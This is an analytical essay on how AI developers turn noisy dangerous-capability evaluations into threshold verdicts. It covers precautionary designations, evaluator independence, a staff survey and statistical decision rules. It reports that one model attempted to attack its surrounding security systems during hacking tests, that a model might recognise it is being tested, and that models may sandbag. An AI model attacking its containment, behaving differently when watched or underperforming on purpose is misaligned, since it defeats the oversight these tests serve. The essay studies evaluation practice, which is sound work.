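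Always taking the highest of several noisy scores causes the opposite error. A model with a true rate of 15% would reach the cut-off about 24% of the time in a single test, and about 57% in at least one of three tests. Pooling the three tests into one with 120 tasks reduces both errors to about 8%. Developers should therefore combine results from the same protocol before comparing different protocols. They should also say in advance how many evaluations they have commissioned and publish every result, so that outsiders can see whether one is missing.

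Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* points out that findings of dangerous capability can also suit developers, because they advertise how powerful the models are. A company raising money may welcome a finding that its model is very good at hacking. But it would benefit most from a score high enough to impress investors and just low enough to avoid new duties, so its interest in publicity doesn't remove the pressure to score below a cut-off.

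### Evaluators depend on developers for access

An evaluator needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer decides when the test starts. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days but had only four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

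A short outside test is likely to miss capabilities because the evaluators have little time to build a harness, try large token budgets or investigate strange results. If its score is close to the developer's, both scores may be right, or both tests may have missed the same capabilities.

Evaluators who criticize a developer too strongly risk losing access to its next model. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. METR has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, but the field is small, and people with the necessary skills have often worked with or for the developers.

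METR's page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with a developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their models' weights. Evaluators can test such models for as long as they like and publish the results without anyone's permission. But the models most likely to cross a threshold first are often still available only inside a company.

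A consultancy may have more money and staff than a nonprofit, but it can have its own conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture for the first evaluation partnership in which outsiders would have access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a commercial arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked other evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement.

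Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would offer access like Anthropic's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements cover more than a quick test before release, and OpenAI says the assessors can see source code, training data and unreleased models where the work requires it.

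The terms still leave OpenAI with a lot of control. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the company can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff they interview. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

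Two of the terms would help a reader spot a suppressed disagreement. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm a statement, and may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. METR used a similar safeguard in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers. METR states there that no hidden information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Neither practice reveals the missing evidence, but a decision-maker can at least see that a conclusion depends on it.

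The November agreements are also unlikely to produce a competing measurement of the capabilities in OpenAI's framework. The first assessments cover whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they didn't. None of the four is a new test of how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network.

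## Deciding when the tests do not settle the matter

When test results conflict, the developer still has to decide whether to treat a threshold as reached. It can make a *precautionary designation*, which means treating the threshold as reached and adding the safeguards without claiming that the model has the dangerous capability. Or it can treat the threshold as not reached until the evidence is stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI both made precautionary designations in 2025, but by 2026 Anthropic was also deciding that thresholds had not been reached on evidence that left a lot of doubt.

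### Claude Opus 4: doubt was enough

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for a model that had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic said the policy also required them if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied these protections, known as the ASL-3 Standard, although it said it still didn't know whether the model needed them.

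The evidence was the mixed set of biology results. The uplift ratio was just inside the acceptable range, but the result on one long virology task was above the level for ruling the threshold in. Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model, had given people less help, and Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 Standard.

ASL-2 required training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards have to withstand sophisticated attackers, though not states. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic uses classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking.

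A stronger harness or a larger trial could have shown that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but the safeguards would have been the same. Only much lower scores could have changed the outcome. If a weak harness had pushed both long virology tasks below 50%, and the control group had happened to do well, Anthropic might have concluded that the model was far enough below the threshold. The precaution protected the decision against noisy and conflicting tests, but it would not have helped if every test had understated the model's capabilities.

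Having the safeguards nearly ready also helped. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on them for future models, although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. A developer with the same scores and no safeguards would have had to delay the release, and might have found the evidence of danger less convincing.

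### OpenAI's two precautionary High designations

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, do multi-step research and run code. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI researcher said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusing prompts that might be intended to help make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review.

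The scores alone can't explain this decision, since the system performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not designated High (ailabwatch, *ChatGPT Agent*). The new tools may have been the reason, because a system that can search and run code could help a novice in ways that a quiz doesn't measure. Timing may also have mattered. In June 2025, OpenAI had set out the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the threshold, so a precaution was easier to take in July than it would have been in the spring.

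A few points more or less on a biology test would probably not have changed ChatGPT agent's designation. But if scores like these could not rule out that ChatGPT agent had reached the threshold, they were weak grounds for concluding that o3 had not, unless the agent's tools account for the whole difference between the two. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the designation a "significant step" and presented it as putting safety first.

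OpenAI judged two models to be below its High threshold for cyber attacks before it first designated one as High. In November 2025, it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the threshold but expected its models to cross it "in the near future". It then judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was also below the threshold, though it described the model's cyber abilities as significantly stronger. OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as High because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it again lacked definitive evidence.

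Sam Altman made a stronger claim. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that this was the first OpenAI model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". He was describing what the model can do, whereas in the system card OpenAI described what it couldn't rule out. Dating the capability's arrival from Altman's post may therefore place it too early.

A different test protocol was more likely to change the negative determinations than the positive one. AISI and Irregular found that larger token budgets raised the cyber scores of models from that period. If OpenAI's tests used small budgets, larger ones might have led it to apply the High designation one or two models earlier. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a larger budget could only have strengthened the case for safeguards.

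An error in the earlier determinations would also weaken the safeguards for the later model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber attacks. This works only if GPT-5.2 is below the dangerous level. If weak tests understated its capability, OpenAI would be sending high-risk traffic to another dangerous model.

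### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

With GPT-6 Astra, the precaution lasted 25 days before OpenAI made a firm determination. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for cyber attacks. It had reached that conclusion the night before, with only preliminary results from the previous few days. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, improved the protection of its weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions during training and testing.

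A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this version, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

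Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September, OpenAI determined that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

This is the sturdiest of the positive determinations, because a model can't memorise a flaw that nobody has found, and an expert can check that the attack works. It is hard to think of a stricter scoring rule that would reverse it. A weaker test protocol could still have missed the capability. OpenAI's published results come from a version of Astra with the level of access that OpenAI gives approved defenders, and the default version might have refused many of the tasks and looked less capable.

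OpenAI also had to interpret the wording of its own definition. Its published account describes successful attacks on browser software and an operating system, and a reluctant developer could have argued that these aren't "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though the definition didn't require it.

After making the determination, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and that judgement also depended on tests. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result can mislead in the same ways as a capability score, for example if Astra recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and added monitors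 that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the monitors may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### Verdicts inherited from earlier models

Developers tend to carry a precautionary designation over from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated the model as High in biology "like other recent models". Anthropic does the same with its threshold for helping novices make known weapons, which it now calls CB-1. This is cautious, but it gives nobody much reason to check whether the first designation was right. If it was wrong, safeguards may keep blocking biologists' harmless questions for years.

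It is riskier to conclude that a model is below a threshold because an earlier model was. In September 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, because the model differed "only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. These weaknesses limited how well either model could stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

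The argument fits the threshold, because a model with poor judgement is a bad replacement for a leading specialist. But a better harness might fix some weaknesses. Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 5, released in July, was limited by unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi was not persuaded by this explanation. A determined user could try clearer instructions, or have a second model review the plan and cut it back. A weakness that such simple help removes is a poor reason to determine that the model is below the threshold.

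Small differences between models also add up. If each model is only modestly better than the one before, a developer can conclude that each is close to a model already cleared, even when the newest is far ahead of the first. Comparing each new model with the most recent one that went through full expert testing would make this less likely.

### How a survey of 16 people replaced the task scores

The evidence used for the automated-research threshold changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The system card for Opus 4.5 lists difficult coding problems from SWE-bench Verified and two suites of Anthropic's own research tasks, such as training a language model and writing a new kind of compiler. It also lists a survey of staff who had used the model. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, most of the tasks were saturated, and the survey of 16 people became the main evidence.

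A survey avoids some problems with task scores because researchers can judge messy work that no program can grade. But it also brings new measurement choices, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much they mattered. The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

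Suppose all 16 had privately put the chance that the model met the threshold at 40%. All of them would have chosen "Unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although a 40% chance is far too high to rule it out. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

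METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. But asking only the people who gave alarming answers to reconsider is bound to bias the result toward reassurance. If four people misunderstand the question, and two give falsely alarming answers while the other two give falsely reassuring ones, the follow-up corrects only the alarming answers.

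The survey's wording may have biased the answers further. Staff read in the survey that it was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Based on its randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It is especially sceptical when they have to estimate the most that could be elicited from a model they've hardly used. The elicitation problem therefore remains, but it now depends on how each employee happened to use the model.

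A different survey could easily have produced a different result. In the first round, 31% of participants thought the chance was 50% or more. A rule requiring unanimity would have left the threshold question open, while a majority rule would have given the same verdict as the follow-up. The verdict was probably right. METR agreed with it because of later evidence, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that releasing the model was correct even though Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

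METR had a more basic objection to the question. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, people might still choose the direction of research. No human researcher would have been fully replaced, but progress could be much faster, and detecting that requires measuring its speed.

### Measuring the speed of research

Anthropic's policy covers this possibility with its second route, the doubling of the rate of progress. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Several estimates of the speed-up appeared within a few months:

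| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, as METR calculated from the unredacted version | 1.97 times |
| Opus 5.5 card, September, according to thezvi | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 times |
| METR's study of Anthropic, November | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The estimates may not all measure quite the same thing. Every published figure is either below 2 or consistent with 2, and the figures differ from each other by as much as they differ from the cut-off.

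METR spent 11 weeks on its November study, with access to internal data and interviews. Its estimate of 1.9 is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the estimate compares how fast the index has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then. The result depends on which date the analyst uses to separate the two periods and which models are in the data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. A company that uses only released models will notice an acceleration late.

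The index may also exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Allowing for such doubts, METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3 times.

The result also depends on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If total progress is 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. For AI alone to double the rate, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. Anthropic's policy sets a lower threshold, which is a doubling in total with automation plausibly behind a substantial part of it. The phrase "AI-attributable 2×" in the card could mean either. A measured speed-up of 2.1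 could meet the policy's threshold, but it would fall short if AI alone had to double the rate.

Staff reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

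A simple model shows how 12 and 1.9 could both be right. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ 12)

With *f* at about 52%, this gives 1.9. If AI had sped up that share of the work only 6-fold, the total would have been about 1.76. Doubling the speed-up that staff report therefore adds only about 0.14 to the overall speed-up, because the work AI doesn't help with takes up most of the remaining time. A developer that used the polls as its indicator would have passed a cut-off of 2 long before the company's progress doubled.

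### The verdict that changed in November

Anthropic also wrote in its September card that external testing was consistent with its determination. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had 10 business days of access for its capability tests, which used five tasks. It didn't set out to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its summary was useful support for Anthropic's view of the model but not a second determination.

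When METR published the larger study on 5 November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra compared it with the policy and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already, thezvi reports. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Later that month Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models.

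That doesn't prove the September determination wrong, since Anthropic had newer models by then. But the policy already covered a doubling that Anthropic *expects*, while the card's main claim was about what its measures *showed*. With an estimate of at least 1.5 and fast-improving models in training, Anthropic might have made the same announcement in September if it had relied on a forecast. Choosing to measure the past rather than forecast the next few months probably mattered more here than any benchmark.

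Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence. McCandlish accepts that the removal makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, because faster progress elsewhere is part of the danger that the threshold is meant to address.

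### What follows an alert at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind says its "alert threshold" flags when a model may reach a critical level before the company next runs its tests. A high score can therefore correctly trigger an alert while the model is still below that level.

After the alert, though, the decision depends on less certain evidence. Google DeepMind modelled how Gemini 3 Pro could help people cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain". A better harness could set off an alert by raising a test score, but it wouldn't make those estimates more certain. The company could keep finding that a model has passed the alert but not the threshold, so it should say at the time of the alert what further result would count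 as reaching the threshold.

### When judgement helps

Developers argue for using judgement because no single test should decide a question this important. The record partly supports them. A mechanical rule might have cleared Opus 4, whose uplift ratio was in the acceptable range, and ChatGPT agent, whose scores were similar to an earlier model's. In both cases, people noticed what the numbers didn't measure and chose the safer course.

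Judgement alone doesn't determine which way doubt should count, so it helped that they also had a default. Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and OpenAI also applied safeguards when it couldn't rule out High capability. Under that default, METR's estimate of 1.9 would count as a doubling because its interval extends to 2.8. A developer that waits for its measures to show a doubling would treat the same estimate as a negative result.

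There is a fair case for using different defaults for different thresholds. Extra biology classifiers inconvenience a limited number of users, whereas assuming that a model dangerously accelerates research could require a company to reorganise its security or slow its work. Developers might also write vaguer thresholds if every doubtful result triggered every safeguard. These are reasons to choose the default for each threshold openly, before the scores are known.

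Relying on judgement becomes a weakness when the developer can also change the question. In February, Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace entry-level researchers. By September, it was asking whether Opus 5.5 could substitute for its research staff, and whether AI had doubled the pace of development. Replacing the whole staff is harder than replacing its most junior members, so that change made a positive finding less likely. Adding the question about pace made one more likely, since Anthropic later met the threshold that way while people still directed the research. The negative verdicts on Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 answer different questions, so they can't be used to show a trend.

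How a developer checks an alarming result is more informative than whether it uses judgement. OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score and built a new test from recent flaws, the result of which could have supported or undercut that doubt. Anthropic doubted five worrying survey answers and asked the same five people to reconsider. Both doubts were reasonable, but only OpenAI's check produced new evidence about the model.

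## Decision rules that tolerate measurement error

Developers can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance how they will turn scores into a verdict. A good rule gives the same verdict when a reasonable change in protocol moves the score, and it doesn't flag every harmless model. It is hard to do both with a small test.

### Six rules applied to one model

Take AISI's hypothetical model, whose success rate is 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose it attempts 40 tasks once with each budget, solving 2 with the smaller and 12 with the larger. The cut-off is 20%, or 8 tasks. The developer could choose among six rules:

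- *One score*: compare the score from one fixed protocol with the cut-off.
- *Upper bound*: clear the model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is below the cut-off.
- *Highest score*: use the highest valid score from any credible protocol.
- *Guard band*: lower the cut-off by a margin for what later users might elicit.
- *Alert level*: run a cheap test first, and a deeper study only if the score reaches a lower alert level.
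- *Weighing losses*: clear the model only if the remaining chance of danger is small compared with the cost of being wrong.

Comparing them takes some assumptions:

- The tasks are independent of each other.
- A harmless model solves 10% of tasks with either budget. A false alarm means treating that model as if it had reached the threshold.
- For the guard band, attackers will later use 200 million tokens, two doublings beyond the larger test, and each doubling adds 5.4 points. That lowers the cut-off from 20% to 9.2%.
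- The alert level is 10% with 2 million tokens, and the deeper study is the test with 50 million.
- For the weighing of losses, a missed danger costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Before the test, the model is equally likely to be dangerous, with a success rate of 20%, or harmless, with a rate of 10%.

| Rule | The developer clears a model that solves | Verdict on this model | False-alarm risk |
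|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 7 tasks or fewer | Below at 2 million tokens, reached at 50 million | 4% |
| Upper bound | 3 or fewer | Below at 2 million, reached at 50 million | 58% |
| Highest score | 7 or fewer with every protocol | Reached | 4% to 8% |
| Guard band | 3 or fewer at 50 million | Reached | 58% |
| Alert level | 3 or fewer at 2 million, or 7 or fewer in the deeper study | Below | 2% to 4% |
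| Weighing losses | None | Reached with either budget | 99% |

The ranges depend on how far luck affects the two tests in the same way. "Reached" includes precautionary designations.

The upper bound accounts for random error but not for the effect of a small token budget. With 2 successes in 40, the bound is 15%, so the developer clears the model. If the model's true success rate is 5% with the smaller budget and 30% with a larger one, a developer who tests with the smaller budget will clear it 86% of the time under this rule.

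The alert level has the same weakness. This model would set off the alert only 14% of the time, so the deeper study would usually not start. Lowering the alert level to 2 tasks raises that chance to 60%, but then 92% of harmless models would set it off too. A better rule would be to start the study whenever the success curve is still rising at the end of the budget.

Using the highest score gives the right verdict here with few false alarms, but each extra protocol makes a false alarm more likely. With ten protocols whose chance errors are independent, a harmless model would reach the cut-off on at least one about 35% of the time. The developer can fix this by repeating the highest-scoring protocol on 40 new tasks and again requiring 8 successes. Fewer than 2% of harmless models would pass both rounds, while a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass the repeat 94% of the time.

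An average over protocols would be a poor substitute, as research on a very different kind of AI shows. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained smartphone positioning systems for mines. One setup easily passed a test based on its average result, although the worst 5% of its training runs did far worse than chance. For a dangerous capability, an average could similarly hide the best results, which are the ones that matter.

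### What a guard band would have to cover

Engineers who inspect products have long dealt with measurements close to a limit. Their standard guide, JCGM 106, appears in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML). The guide distinguishes the *tolerance limit*, which the true value must not exceed, from the *acceptance limit*, the highest measured value that an inspector will accept. The gap between them is called the guard band.

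Without a gap between the limit and the highest measurement accepted, an item exactly at the limit is as likely to pass as to fail, as is a model exactly at its cut-off. A common choice is a gap of 2*u*, where *u* is the measurement's standard uncertainty, or typical error. If errors are normally distributed, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit.

An inspector can also put the band on the other side of the limit. In one of the guide's examples, police use a radar with a 2% uncertainty and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, so they should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. This protects drivers from false accusations but lets some speeding go unpunished. A developer that adds safeguards only once it has proof of danger is following the same rule. A framework meant to protect the public instead needs an acceptance limit below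 the cut-off.

With 40 tasks and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 6.3 points, so a band of 2*u* is 12.6 points wide and the acceptance limit is 7.4%. The hypothetical model scored 5% with 2 million tokens, so it would still pass.

It passes because AI tests don't meet two of the guide's conditions. The guide is for a single quantity with "an essentially unique true value", but a model has a different success rate for every protocol. The guide also assumes that people have already corrected every significant systematic error they know about. A small token budget is a systematic error that usually lowers the score, and developers often leave it uncorrected.

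A guard band for a capability threshold therefore needs a second part:

*w* = 2*u* + *g*

Here *g* is the gain that better elicitation could bring before the next test. Two doublings of the token budget would make *g* 10.8 points. With 40 tasks, the whole band would be 23.4 points wide, more than the cut-off, so no score could pass. With 400 tasks, 2*u* falls to 4 points and the acceptance limit is 5.2%.

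Adding tasks doesn't reduce *g*, though. Going from 2 million tokens to 200 million takes 6.6 doublings, which makes *g* about 36 points. Because *g* alone is then larger than a 20% cut-off, a 2-million-token test can't clear any model against that cut-off, however many tasks it has.

To estimate *g*, a developer could retest ten models from a year ago with today's harnesses and budgets and record how much each one gains. If the next model is similar, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its gain will be larger than all ten. But newer models have usually gained more from large budgets, so the old gains may underestimate the next model's. The gain from a better harness also varies widely between models. If the developer can afford the 200-million-token test, running it is safer than estimating its result.

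Legal metrology also limits how uncertain a usable measurement can be. In one of the guide's examples, 2*u* may be at most a third of the error that the rules permit in an instrument. If a framework required 2*u* to be at most a third of a 20% cut-off, a test would need at least 144 tasks to clear a model, which would have excluded the 40-task test.

Metrology doesn't settle what to do when a result is inconclusive. *Statistical methods*, an ISO guideline on testing whether something meets a requirement, states that it gives no rules for that case. Developers therefore have to specify in their frameworks what they will do by default when a result is inconclusive.

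### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

A guard band limits how often a developer wrongly clears a model, but its usual width takes no account of how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a rule that does. Call the cost of releasing a dangerous model *C*(miss) and the cost of an unnecessary delay *C*(alarm). The developer should release the model only if:

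*P*(dangerous | result) × *C*(miss) ≤ *P*(harmless | result) × *C*(alarm)

Let *L* be the loss ratio, *C*(miss) ÷ *C*(alarm). Rearranging the inequality shows that the odds of danger after the test must be at most 1 ÷ *L*. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before the test, *O*, multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. This ratio compares how probable the result would be from a dangerous model and from a harmless one. The developer can therefore release the model if:

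Λ ≤ 1 ÷ (*L* × *O*)

With a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, Λ must be 0.01 or less.

Kaur works this out for tests in which the model produces no harmful output or just one. For *k* successes on *n* independent tasks, the ordinary binomial formula gives:

Λ = (*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀)^*k* × ((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀))^(*n* − *k*)

The success rate is *p*₁ for a dangerous model and *p*₀ for a harmless one. If *p*₁ is 20% and *p*₀ is 10%, Λ is 0.046 for the hypothetical model's 2 successes in 40 and about 151 for its 12 successes. The 2 successes reduce the odds of danger by a factor of 22. With a loss ratio of 100, the developer needs a factor of 100 to clear the model, so it keeps the safeguards. It would clear the model if the loss ratio were 10.

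The starting odds matter just as much. If the developer believed before the test that the model had a 1% chance of being dangerous, the limit on Λ would rise from 0.01 to 0.99, and even a model that solved 5 tasks would pass. Developers can therefore get a passing result by starting from a low probability of danger. They should choose the starting odds and the loss ratio before the test and publish them.

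Kaur also calculates how many trials a developer needs if none of them produces a harmful output:

| Success rate of a dangerous model | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

These numbers assume a loss ratio of 100, even starting odds, a fixed scoring rule, independent trials and a harmless model whose rate is half the dangerous model's. If the harmless model's rate were a tenth instead, 509 trials would be enough in the first row. If the trials came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's approximate correction would raise 915 to about 1,740.

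For a dangerous rate of 20%, the same formula gives 40 trials, so the 40-task test is just large enough to satisfy the rule, but only if the model solves none of the tasks. For rarer successes, the main obstacle is writing enough tasks. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt, so 9,204 attempts would cost about $92,000, which a large developer can afford. But METR's expanded suite had only 228 tasks, many of them related.

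Kaur points out that the success rates also depend on how evaluators elicit the model's behaviour, which the calculation so far has ignored. The hypothetical model is above the cut-off with 50 million tokens, but it succeeds only 5% of the time with 2 million. If a harmless model would succeed 2.5% of the time with 2 million tokens, putting these two rates into the formula gives a Λ of 1.5, so the same 2 successes are now weak evidence of danger.

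Evaluators can estimate the rate for a dangerous model by running the same test on a *positive control*, a model they know has the capability. If the control also scores 5%, a low score from the new model is little evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. However, a control can't reveal whether the new model is sandbagging.

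Good elicitation can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Three independent campaigns that all fail would bring Λ below 0.01. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of harmless models, it would take 12 failures to reach the same threshold. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on the last.

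The binomial formula suits thresholds that depend on how *often* a model succeeds. If a model solves 1 of the 40 tasks, the formula still favours classifying it as harmless, because a dangerous model should have solved about 8. But if the threshold depends on whether a model can do something at all, such as break into a hardened system, one reproducible success may be enough to show that the model has crossed it.

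### Which proposals change the decision

Most proposed reforms concern what developers publish or when they test. Some could reverse the conclusion about the hypothetical model, while others would only help outsiders notice that the conclusion was wrong.

Publishing a capability curve instead of a single score changes a decision only if the framework specifies how to read the curve. Otherwise, a developer could show the rise from 5% to 30% and still base its verdict on the 5% score. The verdict would change if the framework set the budget at 50 million tokens or required a precautionary designation whenever the curve was still rising.

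Fixing the protocol in advance stops a developer from choosing the more convenient score after seeing both. Laboratories already do something similar. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, notes that the same measurement can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one, so laboratories and their customers should agree on the rule before anyone measures. But a fixed protocol could commit an AI developer to a limit of 2 million tokens and guarantee the wrong verdict. A developer should fix a minimum protocol and promise to count any valid higher score from a stronger protocol.

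McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, which they developed with advice from 23 experts. Among other things, it asks developers to report:

- which results would rule the capability in or out
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores
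- results under alternative test conditions
- what evidence would disprove the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

STREAM covers the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues say it doesn't assess the tests themselves or the conclusions that developers draw. A developer could report 2 successes in 40 tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens, explain its methods fully and still clear the hypothetical model. STREAM's item on alternative conditions would be the most useful one in this case, because a reader would ask what happened with a larger budget. If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

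Kaur's reporting template adds the statistics a reader needs to apply the loss-based rule, such as the exact number of independent trials, the loss ratio and the result for a positive control. In nine public reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, which outside readers need to calculate an interval.

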